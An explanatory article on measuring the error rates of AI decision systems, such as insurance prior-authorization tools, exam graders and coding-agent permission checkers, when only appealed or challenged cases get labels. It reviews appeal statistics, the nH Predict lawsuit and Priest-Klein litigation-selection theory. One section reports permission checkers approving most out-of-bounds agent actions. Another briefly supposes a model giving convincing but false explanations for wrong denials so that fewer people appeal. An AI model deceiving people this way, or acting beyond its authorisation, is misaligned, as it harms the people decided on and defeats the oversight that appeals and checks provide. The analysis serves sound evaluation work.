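# Evaluating AI judges when ground truth comes only from contested cases

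## Decisions, challenges and the labels they leave

An AI reviewer is an AI system that decides cases one by one, such as whether to approve a request for medical treatment, what score to give an essay, or whether to let another program's action run. Anyone who relies on one needs an estimate of how many mistakes it makes. In a laboratory test the estimate is easy to get, because the testers already know the right answer to every case. In everyday use there is often no answer key, and a mistake comes to light only when somebody makes a *challenge*. A challenge is any act that causes someone to check the decision, such as an appeal, a regrade request, a dispute, or an override. The outcome of the check is the *verdict*, which evaluators use as the decision's label, marking it right or wrong.

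People choose which decisions to challenge, so these labels are not a random sample. Suppose a model denies 1,000 requests for treatment, 50 patients appeal, and 30 of them win. Nobody reviews the other 950 denials or any of the approvals, so there is no evidence about how many approvals were wrong. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 950 patients who didn't appeal had a good claim, to 98%, if all of them did. A critic who says the model is wrong 60% of the time (30 out of 50) and an insurer who says 3% (30 out of 1,000) are therefore both claiming more than the evidence supports.

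### Where challenges supply the labels

Health insurance is the best-documented setting. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% of 93 large American health insurers surveyed in 2024 used AI for some part of their operations. In Texas, an automated scoring engine has graded written answers in school exams since December 2023. Schools filed 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, according to Texas Tribune figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Social media platforms remove posts with automated classifiers and learn of many mistaken removals only when the user who wrote the post appeals. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, now submit some of their actions to a second model called a permission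 checker, and a user may notice a wrong block because the work stalls. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes since November 2025, and it is up to the losing party to contest a bad award.

### Which cells anyone sees

Every decision belongs in one of eight cells. It is adverse (a denial, a low mark, a removal, a block) or favourable; it is right or wrong; and somebody challenges it or nobody does. With the numbers from the example, the cells look like this:

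| Decision | Truth | Challenged | Not challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | Wrong | a = 30, **seen** | b, unseen |
| Adverse | Right | c = 20, **seen** | d, unseen |
| Favourable | Wrong | almost always empty | f, unseen |
| Favourable | Right | almost always empty | g, unseen |

The insurer knows that b and d add up to 950 and that f and g add up to the number of approvals, but not how either total is split. It can see only a and c, and those counts are accurate only if the verdicts are correct.

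Real programmes leave a similar share of decisions without a label. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the American health programme for older people. Its figures do not separate AI from human decisions. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and denied 4.1 million wholly or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. A verdict therefore exists for roughly 0.9% of all the decisions. The other 3.6 million or so denials and all of the approvals have none.

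The approvals go unchecked because usually only the person harmed by a decision can challenge it or wants to. A patient who gets approval for a useless operation does not appeal. Nor does a student whose mark is too high. Under the British exam rules in *Review of marking for GCSE AS and A level results*, a review can lower a mark as well as raise it, so a student who suspects the examiner was generous is better off not requesting one. Permission checkers have a similar asymmetry by design, since they notify the agent when they block an action but simply let an approved action run.

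In the extreme case, a reviewer that approves every request receives no appeals and has no decisions reversed, so its record looks perfect if judged by challenges alone. This nearly happened in WISeR, a Medicare programme in which technology companies have screened requests for certain treatments in six states since January 2026. One of the companies, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically in the meantime, according to government records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

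The programme's safeguards also apply mostly to denials. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A human clinician must review every denial, while approvals may be automatic, and a company loses its payment for a denial that a patient later overturns on appeal. CMS also promises to audit the companies' decisions. These audits could cover the cases that appeals miss, if the auditors sample approvals and unappealed denials as well.

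### The basic rates

Five rates follow from the table. Two of them, sensitivity and specificity, depend on what counts as a positive. Here, a positive is a case that deserves an adverse decision, such as a request that the insurance plan does not cover or an action that the user never authorised.

- **Error rate (e)**: the share of all decisions of a stated kind that are wrong, challenged or not. For denials, e = (a + b) / (a + b + c + d).
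- **Challenge rate (q)**: the share of those decisions that somebody challenges. For denials, q = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), which is 50/1,000 or 5% in the example.
- **Overturn rate (o)**: the share of challenged decisions that end in a reversal, o = a / (a + c), here 30/50 or 60%.
- **Sensitivity**: the share of true positives that the reviewer catches, (c + d) / (c + d + f).
- **Specificity**: the share of true negatives that the reviewer leaves alone, g / (g + a + b).

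A log of decisions and appeals is enough to work out q and o. The other three rates all contain unseen cells, and very different values of them fit the same log. Suppose that the model also approved 9,000 requests, and compare two ways in which the blanks might be filled:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate, denials | 5% | 5% |
| Overturn rate, denials | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong denials, of 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
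| Wrong approvals, of 9,000 | 450 | 90 |
| Error rate, denials | 20% | 60% |
| Error rate, all decisions | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 82% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 93.7% |

In scenario B, the overturn rate equals the error rate for denials. The two rates match only when wrong and right denials are equally likely to be challenged.

The overturn rate can also change while the reviewer stays the same. In Texas, the number of rescoring requests rose from 21,620 in spring 2025 to 64,489 a year later, but the number of raised scores only doubled, to just over 13,300, so the overturn rate fell from about 31% to about 21%. The marking may have improved, but it is just as possible that schools sent in weaker cases as they made more requests.

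Filling every cell takes labels that do not depend on challenges. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, did this for the permission checkers of three coding agents. They ran the agents on software-operations tasks for which a benchmark lists the objects that the agent may change, and compared each approval or block with that list. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 actions that were out of bounds and blocked 12 of 116 that were allowed, which gives a sensitivity of 7% and a specificity of 90%. (The test was a hard one: across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.)

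Of Codex's 90 errors, 78 were wrong approvals and 12 were wrong blocks. An evaluator who investigated all 18 of its blocks and none of its approvals would find only the 12 wrong blocks. Even with perfect verdicts, the evaluator would naturally conclude that the checker is too strict and should be loosened, which would be the wrong repair.

### Three ways for a label to go missing

Machine-learning researchers call this general problem *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes are visible only for cases selected by an earlier decision. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give lending, hiring and medical tests as examples. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so it lacks outcomes for the people it turned away. When labels come from appeals, they are scarcest among the approvals.

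The harm from a missing label depends on why it is missing, and statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. A man's weight log with gaps in it can illustrate them.

If a loose battery in the scale causes the gaps, they are unrelated to his weight or anything else in the log. The entries are *missing completely at random*, and the average of the rest is sound.

If instead he weighs himself every weekday but only on some Saturdays, and he tends to be heavier on Saturdays, the plain average will be too low. Because the log records the day of the week, he can correct this by averaging weekdays and Saturdays separately, then combining the two averages in proportion to how many of each day there were. Statisticians call the missing entries *missing at random*, a misleading name that means the gaps depend only on recorded facts.

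Reweighting by weekday won't correct the average if a man skips weighing himself on mornings when he feels heavy. Whether he records a weight then depends on what it would have been, even among mornings of the same weekday, so the data are *missing not at random*.

Let Y = 1 if a decision is wrong, D = 1 if it has a label, and X be everything on file about the case. Labels are missing completely at random if P(D = 1 | X, Y) is constant, and missing at random if it depends only on X. They are missing not at random if this probability still depends on Y among cases with the same X.

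An estimate of the error rate for all 1,000 denials would depend heavily on the assumption that labels are missing at random. Suppose 200 of the denials concern expensive treatments, where 32 patients appeal and 24 win (75%), and 800 concern cheap ones, where 18 appeal and 6 win (33%). If appeals are effectively random within each group, the error rate for all denials is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 33%, or about 42%, well below the raw 60% among appealed denials.

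That condition is doubtful, because a patient's doctor knows things about the case that aren't in the insurer's file, and she will fight harder when she is sure the denial is a mistake. Appeals are then not missing at random, and the 42% is wrong too, by an amount we can't calculate from the appeals alone. Ulichney and Coston, whose own method assumes that labels are missing at random, note that observed data can't be used to test this assumption directly.

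Their method has another requirement that is easier to check: every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Approvals don't meet it, because when nobody ever challenges an approval, there are no labelled approvals to reweight.

### Accuracy of which decisions

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which decisions it covers. In scenario A, the model is right in 93.5% of all its decisions, 80% of its denials, and 40% of the denials that patients appealed. If 1,500 of the 10,000 requests are borderline and account for 500 of the 650 errors, the model is right on 67% of the borderline requests and 98% of the rest. An insurer could also raise the overall figure without improving the model by requiring advance approval for more treatments that are easy to approve.

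In live disputes, people sometimes confuse contested cases with all cases. In 2025 the Dallas school district asked Texas to rescore more than 5,400 written answers, and about 35% received higher scores, as the teachers' association ATPE reports in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*. District officials took this as a reason to seriously doubt the automated grader. The result may justify that doubt, but the 35% applies only to answers the district chose to contest.

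A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that the model has a "90% error rate", on the grounds that over 90% of denials are reversed through an internal appeal or by a judge. They also say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, a figure taken from a different kind of insurance plan. On those numbers, of every 1,000 patients denied care, two appeal and about 1.8 win, so the 90% is an overturn rate for appealed denials, and the other 998 denials have no verdict. UnitedHealthcare says that the tool did not make coverage decisions, as JD Supra reports. The parties were still in litigation in August 2026.

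Federal inspectors have since published better figures for one part of this business, admissions to skilled nursing facilities, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, ninety times the share given in the complaint, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. For naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, the overturn rate was 97%. The inspectors concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed and that the denials nobody appealed were a cause for concern, but they did not call either overturn rate an error rate.

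## What an overturn rate can and cannot show

The inspectors had good reason for that restraint, because a reviewer that is nearly always right can still lose half of the challenges against it. Suppose a model denies 1,000 requests and 50 of the denials (5%) are wrong. Patients with a good claim are more likely to appeal, so suppose 40% of those wrongly denied do, compared with 2% of the others. That makes 20 appeals against wrong denials and 19 against right ones. If every appeal is decided correctly, 20 of the 39 succeed, an overturn rate of 51%. Judging the model by its appeals alone would suggest that 49% of its denials are right, when the true figure is 95%.

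### The odds formula

To see where the 51% comes from, let w be the chance that someone challenges a wrong decision and r the chance that someone challenges a right one. A share e × w of all decisions is then both wrong and challenged, and a share (1 − e) × r is both right and challenged. The overturn rate is the wrong share of that total:

o = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

The formula is simpler in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Dividing o by 1 − o cancels the long denominator and leaves

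o / (1 − o) = e / (1 − e) × R, where R = w / r

R is the *challenge ratio*, the chance that a wrong decision draws a challenge divided by the chance that a right one does. In words, the odds of reversal among challenged decisions equal the odds of error among all decisions, multiplied by R. In the example, R is 40% / 2% = 20 and the odds of error are 50 / 950, or 1/19. The odds of reversal are therefore 20/19, which is 51%. (This is a form of Bayes' rule. A challenge is evidence that the decision was wrong, and R measures how strong that evidence is.)

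w and r affect the overturn rate only through their ratio, R. If a simpler appeal form doubled both, the number of appeals would double and the overturn rate would stay the same. But if the form mainly encouraged people with weak claims to appeal, both R and the overturn rate would fall. In Texas, a drop in R of about 40% would by itself explain why the overturn rate for rescored exam answers fell from 31% to 21%.

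### How much depends on R

The table gives the overturn rate for four reviewers of very different quality, assuming correct verdicts.

| R | 1% of decisions wrong | 5% wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 21% | 56% | 83% |
| 20 | 17% | 51% | 83% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

An overturn rate of about 50% appears three times, for reviewers that are wrong in 1%, 5% and 50% of their decisions. High overturn rates are especially hard to interpret because reviewers with very different error rates can have nearly the same overturn rate. At R = 100, the overturn rates of reviewers that are wrong in 20% and 50% of their decisions differ by only three percentage points.

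In the top row R is below 1, so the overturn rate understates the reviewer's error rate. For R to fall below 1, wrong decisions must look more acceptable than right ones, or the people they harm must be less able to challenge them. If people just couldn't tell wrong decisions from right ones, they would challenge both equally often and R would be 1. For example, a model might give convincing but false explanations for its mistaken denials. Suppose it makes 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong, and 2% of the patients with wrong denials appeal, compared with 8% of the rest. If 4 of the 68 appeals succeed, the insurer could cite an overturn rate of 6% even though 20% of its denials were wrong.

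### Dividing reversals by all decisions

A company defending its reviewer may prefer to divide the number of reversals by the total number of decisions. This rate is q × o. In the opening example it is 20 / 1,000, or 2%, but the true error rate is 5%.

Since q × o = e × w, the figure is the error rate multiplied by w, and it equals the error rate only if everyone with a wrong decision challenges it. It also looks better when appeals get harder. If the insurer lengthened the form until half of the patients gave up, whatever the merit of their claims, reversals would fall from 2% of denials to 1%, even though the model made just as many mistakes.

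The same number of reversals can look large or small depending on the denominator. In KFF's national figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024, insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000 denials. That is 81% of the denials that patients appealed, 9% of all denials, and 0.7% of all decisions, but none of these percentages is an error rate.

### Bounds that need no assumption about who challenges

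Even without knowing R, we can put limits on the error rate, like the 3% and 98% for the insurer with 50 appeals. Wrong decisions that someone challenged make up a share q × o of all decisions. Wrong decisions that nobody challenged add anything from zero to 1 − q. So

q·o ≤ e ≤ q·o + (1 − q)

In the opening example, q is 3.9% and the bounds are 2% and 98%. The true value of 5% lies between them, but nobody could have determined it from the appeals.

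The gap between the bounds is always 1 − q, the share of decisions that nobody challenged. Collecting more appeals at the same challenge rate doesn't narrow it. The upper bound also equals 1 − q × (1 − o), which counts every decision as wrong except those that survived a challenge. When nearly all challenges succeed, hardly any decisions have survived one, so the upper bound is close to 100%.

These bounds assume only that the verdicts are correct. A further assumption can tighten them. For example, if wrong decisions are at least as likely as right ones to be challenged, the error rate can't exceed the overturn rate.

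### Nursing-facility denials in Medicare Advantage

The inspector general's data cover 19 parent companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). In June 2024, these companies denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay.

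HHS OIG found that patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. Of every 1,000 denials, 171 were overturned, 9 were upheld, and 820 were never appealed. The error rate for denials is therefore between 17.1%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, and 99.1%, if all of them were wrong.

Where the share of wrong denials falls in that range depends on R. At the low end, every patient with a wrong denial appealed, and R is 92. If R were 20, as in the opening example, 49% of the denials would be wrong, and if R were 1, 95% would be. Even the lowest share reflects badly on the insurers, because it means at least one denial in six was wrong.

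A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. The overturn rates there are much lower, but the bounds look surprisingly similar:

| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
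| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Wrong denials, as a share of denials | 17% to 99% | 13% to 82% | 13% to 77% |
| Wrong denials, as a share of all requests | 2% to 12% | 7% to 44% | 8% to 50% |

These figures can't establish which kind of care has the most wrongful denials, because the ranges overlap in every case. Nursing facilities have by far the highest overturn rate, but the lower bounds on the share of denials that were wrongful differ by only four points. As a share of all requests, the lower bound is smallest for nursing facilities, because insurers deny so few of those requests.

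Some reversals might also be concessions on denials that were right. At this stage the insurer reconsiders its own decision, and if it upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer. Losing there would hurt the plan's official quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises the possibility that insurers expect few appeals and would rather give in to them than take that risk. If a third of the 171 reversals were such concessions, the lower bound would drop from 17% to 11%.

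*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that its members appealed. A rate that high could mean that the denials were indefensible or that the insurer habitually concedes appeals, and the percentage alone can't show which.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict makes a much stronger claim from weaker numbers. The estates of Gene B. Lokken and Dale Henry Tetzloff filed the original *Class Action Complaint* in November 2023. Its error rate is based on the claim that over 90% of denials are reversed, which the estates make only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but have not confirmed. They give no count of denials or appeals.

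The only challenge rate in the complaint is the 0.2%, which comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Taking it at face value, the bounds are

0.2% × 90% = 0.18% and 0.18% + 99.8% = 99.98%

Given the plaintiffs' numbers, the error rate for denials could be anywhere from about 0.18% to nearly 100%. It is 90% only if R = 1, meaning that patients with hopeless claims appealed as often as patients with good ones.

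The plaintiffs cite the 0.2% appeal rate to show that UnitedHealth could count on patients not to appeal, but such a low rate also limits what the reversals can show about the denials nobody appealed. With the 18% appeal rate that the inspectors found for nursing-facility admissions, a 90% overturn rate would put the lower bound on wrong denials at 16%, ninety times the bound at a 0.2% appeal rate.

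It isn't clear which appeals the 90% covers. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported it as the share of appeals that succeed before federal administrative law judges, whereas the complaint also includes internal appeals. The difference could be large. Suppose 100 patients appeal to their insurer, which reverses 60 of the denials. Ten of the other 40 patients then appeal to a judge, and nine win. The overturn rate is 90% before the judge but 69% for all 100 patients.

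According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's nursing-home care in July 2022 and rejected his family's appeal. A tally of appeal outcomes would therefore count the denial in the model's favour, even though his estate disputes that the denial was correct.

UnitedHealth's lawyers later asked the plaintiffs what the 90% and 0.2% figures were based on. In written answers from September 2025, attached to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs cited articles in the news outlet STAT, three former naviHealth employees, a Senate investigation, and conversations with more than 150 people who believed the tool had affected their claims. These sources could show a good deal about how naviHealth worked, but people who contact a lawyer about a denial are also a selected group. The plaintiffs objected that the question was premature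 because the company had not meaningfully taken part in the exchange of evidence.

UnitedHealth denies both allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, adds that the claim that 90% of denials are reversed appears to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, including other companies'. If so, the 90% isn't even an overturn rate for nH Predict. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) describes posts that presented the "90% error rate" as breaking news in September 2026, almost three years after the lawsuit began.

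### What is known of the algorithm's part

The inspectors' findings about naviHealth leave its error rate uncertain, though they may seem to support the plaintiffs. The company handled half of all requests for nursing-facility admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, so it issued about 58% of all denials. Of its denials that were appealed, 97% were overturned. If patients appealed its denials at the overall rate of 18%, between 17% and 99% of its denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

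But a company made those denials, and nH Predict's part in them is disputed. The tool forecasts by comparing a patient with a database of six million others. Most of the well-known complaints concern patients already in a facility, like Lokken, whose coverage ended too soon in their doctors' view, while the inspectors' data concern requests to enter one. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that naviHealth also uses nH Predict to reject those requests, and UnitedHealth denies it. If UnitedHealth is right, the 97% has nothing to do with the algorithm.

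Denial rates for other kinds of care also make it hard to blame the tool for naviHealth's strictness. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of those for long-term care hospitals, again higher rates than those of insurers or other contractors. Yet UnitedHealth's side said in a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. In an *Order* (2026) on the exchange of evidence, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that statement because the plaintiffs had offered nothing to counter it. So naviHealth can be stricter than its peers without the algorithm, although the algorithm may still add to its denials where staff do use it.

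The same order mentions a Senate finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth introduced both together, so the increase can't show which was responsible. A higher denial rate also doesn't prove that more denials were wrong.

Even if staff relied on nH Predict for every denial, an overturn rate would measure the denials, not the forecasts behind them. A 17-day forecast could be accurate on average for a certain kind of patient and still be a bad reason to stop paying for one such patient's care on day 17. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never appealed.

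The lawsuit may not produce that comparison. A judge has dismissed most of the claims, leaving two about breach of contract and good faith. They concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court could settle that without knowing how many denials were wrong. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for the case to proceed on behalf of all affected members, and allowed a trial from about December 2027. Those dates may slip, since the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline in September and asked the parties to propose changes to the others. The court required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how staff use it, but not the tool's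 data, rules or source code.

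## Who challenges, and why: the theory of which disputes reach court

Turning an overturn rate into an error rate requires a value for R, which depends on how people decide whether to fight a decision. Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar choice for more than forty years. Many lawsuits settle, so judging the law from its verdicts poses much the same problem as judging a reviewer from its appeals. The best-known theory is from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They asked which disputes go to trial and what share of those the plaintiff (the party who sues) should win.

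### The Priest-Klein model

The model places every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence case, the position y might measure how careless the defendant was, with higher values for more careless defendants. The law sets a *decision standard*, y*, on this line. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is above y* and loses if it is below, so anyone who knew y exactly would know the outcome.

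Neither party does. The plaintiff's estimate, y_p, and the defendant's, y_d, each equal y plus a random error. The two errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each party then converts its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win:

P_p = Φ((y_p − y*) / σ) and P_d = Φ((y_d − y*) / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A party whose estimate equals the standard puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, and a party whose estimate is one standard deviation above it puts that chance at 84%.

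Let J be the damages at stake, C the two parties' combined costs of a trial, and S their combined costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept any settlement that beats what she expects from a trial, and the defendant will pay any sum below what he expects a trial to cost him. They go to trial only if her minimum is higher than his maximum, which happens when

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Suppose the damages are $90,000, and each party would spend $20,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. The right-hand side is then $30,000 / $90,000, or one third, the value Priest and Klein used in their simulations. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 40%, she will take anything above $39,000 and he will pay up to $51,000, so they settle. If both are more optimistic, and put it at 70% and 30%, she wants at least $48,000 and he will pay no more than $42,000, so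 they go to trial.

Such disagreements arise mostly in close cases. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, illustrate this with a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate falls on the standard, she puts her chance at 50% and he puts it at 16%. That 34-point gap is just wide enough for a trial in the example above. If her estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, she puts her chance at about 2% and he puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates are as far apart as before, but their probabilities differ by only 2 points, so they settle. When a case is clearly strong or clearly hopeless, both parties can be wrong about the details and still agree on who would win.

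The model assumes that the parties do not honestly share what they know. One might object that if they did, they could agree on the plaintiff's chances and settle every case. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, reply that it is unclear whether any way of bargaining would give both sides a reason to be honest.

### Why win rates approach 50%

A simplified version of the model shows where its most famous prediction comes from. It assumes that disputes are normally distributed along the line, and that the parties try every dispute within a certain distance of the standard and settle the rest. The table gives that distance in standard deviations of the disputes. The standard is one standard deviation above the average dispute under the strict law and one below it under the lenient law.

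| Distance within which disputes go to trial | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate, strict law | Plaintiffs' win rate, lenient law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 48% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 48% | 52% |

As the parties' errors shrink, they disagree only about disputes very close to the standard, so the band of trials gets narrower. A narrow band contains about as many disputes just above the standard as just below it, and plaintiffs win about half of them. (In the full model, the chance of a trial falls off gradually with distance, but it does so equally on both sides.)

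The two right-hand columns show why Priest and Klein thought win rates at trial reveal so little. If every dispute went to trial, replacing the strict law with the lenient one would raise plaintiffs' win rate from 16% to 84%. In the narrowest band, the same change raises it only from 48% to 52%.

Priest and Klein believed that real courts were close to this limit, because only about 1% of American cases reached trial and they assumed that the rest settled. But judges end many cases without a trial, for example by dismissing them. Klerman and Lee's review puts the settlement rate at about two thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. On those figures, the middle rows of the table are a better guide than the last row. No one could observe the limit itself, because parties who made no errors would settle every case.

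### Which of the claims are true

Priest and Klein argued from simulations and diagrams and did not prove their results. Lee and Klerman separated six claims in the original article and set out which are true:

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' errors shrink to zero, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50%, if both sides have equal stakes | Proved |
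| Asymmetric stakes | As the errors shrink, the party with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved |
| Irrelevance of dispute distribution | As the errors shrink, the mix of strong and weak disputes stops affecting the win rate | Proved |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
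| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the people who apply it | False |

The proofs work for almost any distribution of disputes, as long as it has no gaps, jumps or infinite peaks.

A manufacturer facing a product-liability case illustrates the asymmetric-stakes result. Losing at trial would hurt its reputation, so it will pay generously to settle unless it is confident of winning. As a result, it wins most of the cases it takes to trial.

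Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, had already refuted the last claim. They argued that selection is only partial in practice, so it shrinks changes in the win rate but doesn't eliminate them. In the table of win rates, the change in the law raises the win rate by 24 points when about a quarter of disputes reach trial. The increase would be 68 points if every dispute went to trial, but 24 points is still easy to detect.

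Whether an evaluator can rely on this is disputed. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, objects that models in which such inferences are valid are hard to distinguish from models in which they aren't. Assuming the conditions that make them valid is therefore little more than assuming that selection isn't a problem.

### When one side knows more

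Priest and Klein assume that both parties are equally well informed. In practice, a surgeon may know that he made a mistake while his patient can only suspect it. Bebchuk (1984) showed in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* how such private knowledge can prevent a settlement.

In the simplest version, the plaintiff doesn't know how strong her case is and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Defendants who expect to lose at trial pay it and those who expect to win refuse, so the cases that go to trial are the defendants' strongest.

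*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) used a model of this kind to challenge the 50% prediction. Suppose the stake is $100 and a trial costs each side $10. Half of the defendants would lose at trial 80% of the time, and the other half 20%. Each defendant knows his own chances, but the plaintiffs can't tell the two groups apart.

A plaintiff does best by demanding $90, the most a defendant with a weak defence will pay ($80 in expected damages plus $10 in costs). Defendants with a strong defence expect to lose only $30 at trial, so they refuse and go to trial. Plaintiffs therefore win 20% of trials, although they would win 50% if every case were tried. If the strong defendants lost 40% of the time instead, the win rate at trial would be 40%, so the rate depends on how often strong defendants lose and does not tend towards 50%.

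When plaintiffs have the private knowledge, the bias is usually reversed, and they win more often at trial. Gelbach goes further than Shavell by showing that any win rate is possible even if neither side has an advantage and both sides' estimates are almost perfect. The 50% result therefore depends on more than the parties' accuracy. The rival models still support Priest and Klein's more basic point that trials are not a random sample of disputes.

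### What court records show

Testing these theories properly requires knowing how settled cases would have ended, and that information is rare. Klerman and Lee's review describes two studies that had it. In one, Studdert and Mello asked experts to read the files of medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

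If we treat a trial as the challenge, R is 10/23, or 0.43. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of those that reached trial would, because the parties had settled so many of the good ones. An observer who saw only the trials would think that patients' claims were much weaker than they were.

The other study concerns thirteenth-century England, where private citizens prosecuted crimes and could settle with the accused. For a time, judges ignored the settlements and asked juries for a verdict. The share of guilty verdicts differed by 45 percentage points between settled and unsettled cases.

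Other researchers have had to test the theory less directly. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates with win rates across judges and types of case in American federal courts. Where only about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of those trials. Where trials were more common, win rates varied widely, as the model predicts. Waldfogel also used the model to estimate what court records don't show directly. The estimates suggest that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, defendants had more at stake in injury cases, and injury cases were the hardest to predict. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, later compared such estimates with independent evidence and found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

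Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, looked for the same pattern in Taiwan, which has a very different legal system. They studied 476,709 civil cases, of which only 24% settled. Plaintiffs won at least part of their claim in about 86% of the cases that judges decided, far from half.

Chang and Hubbard then grouped the cases by court, procedure and subject. In groups where the settlement rate was 10 percentage points higher, the win rate was only one or two points closer to 50%. They found no such relationship in cases worth more than $75,000. The data support the direction of Priest and Klein's prediction, but the win rate in Taiwan was far from 50%.

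New York's records seem to show no selection. Lawyers there who work for a share of the winnings must file a statement when a case ends, even if the client receives nothing. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed statements from 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of cases settled and that the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases, after allowing for the risk of losing at trial.

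Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that the distribution of settlements in New York closely resembled the distribution of court awards. They built a model without selection bias that fits these data, but they also showed that generalised versions of the standard models fit them, so the data can't show which model is right. The data also measure money rather than the strength of claims, and a settlement of $50,000 could reflect a near-certain claim to $50,000 or an even chance of $100,000.

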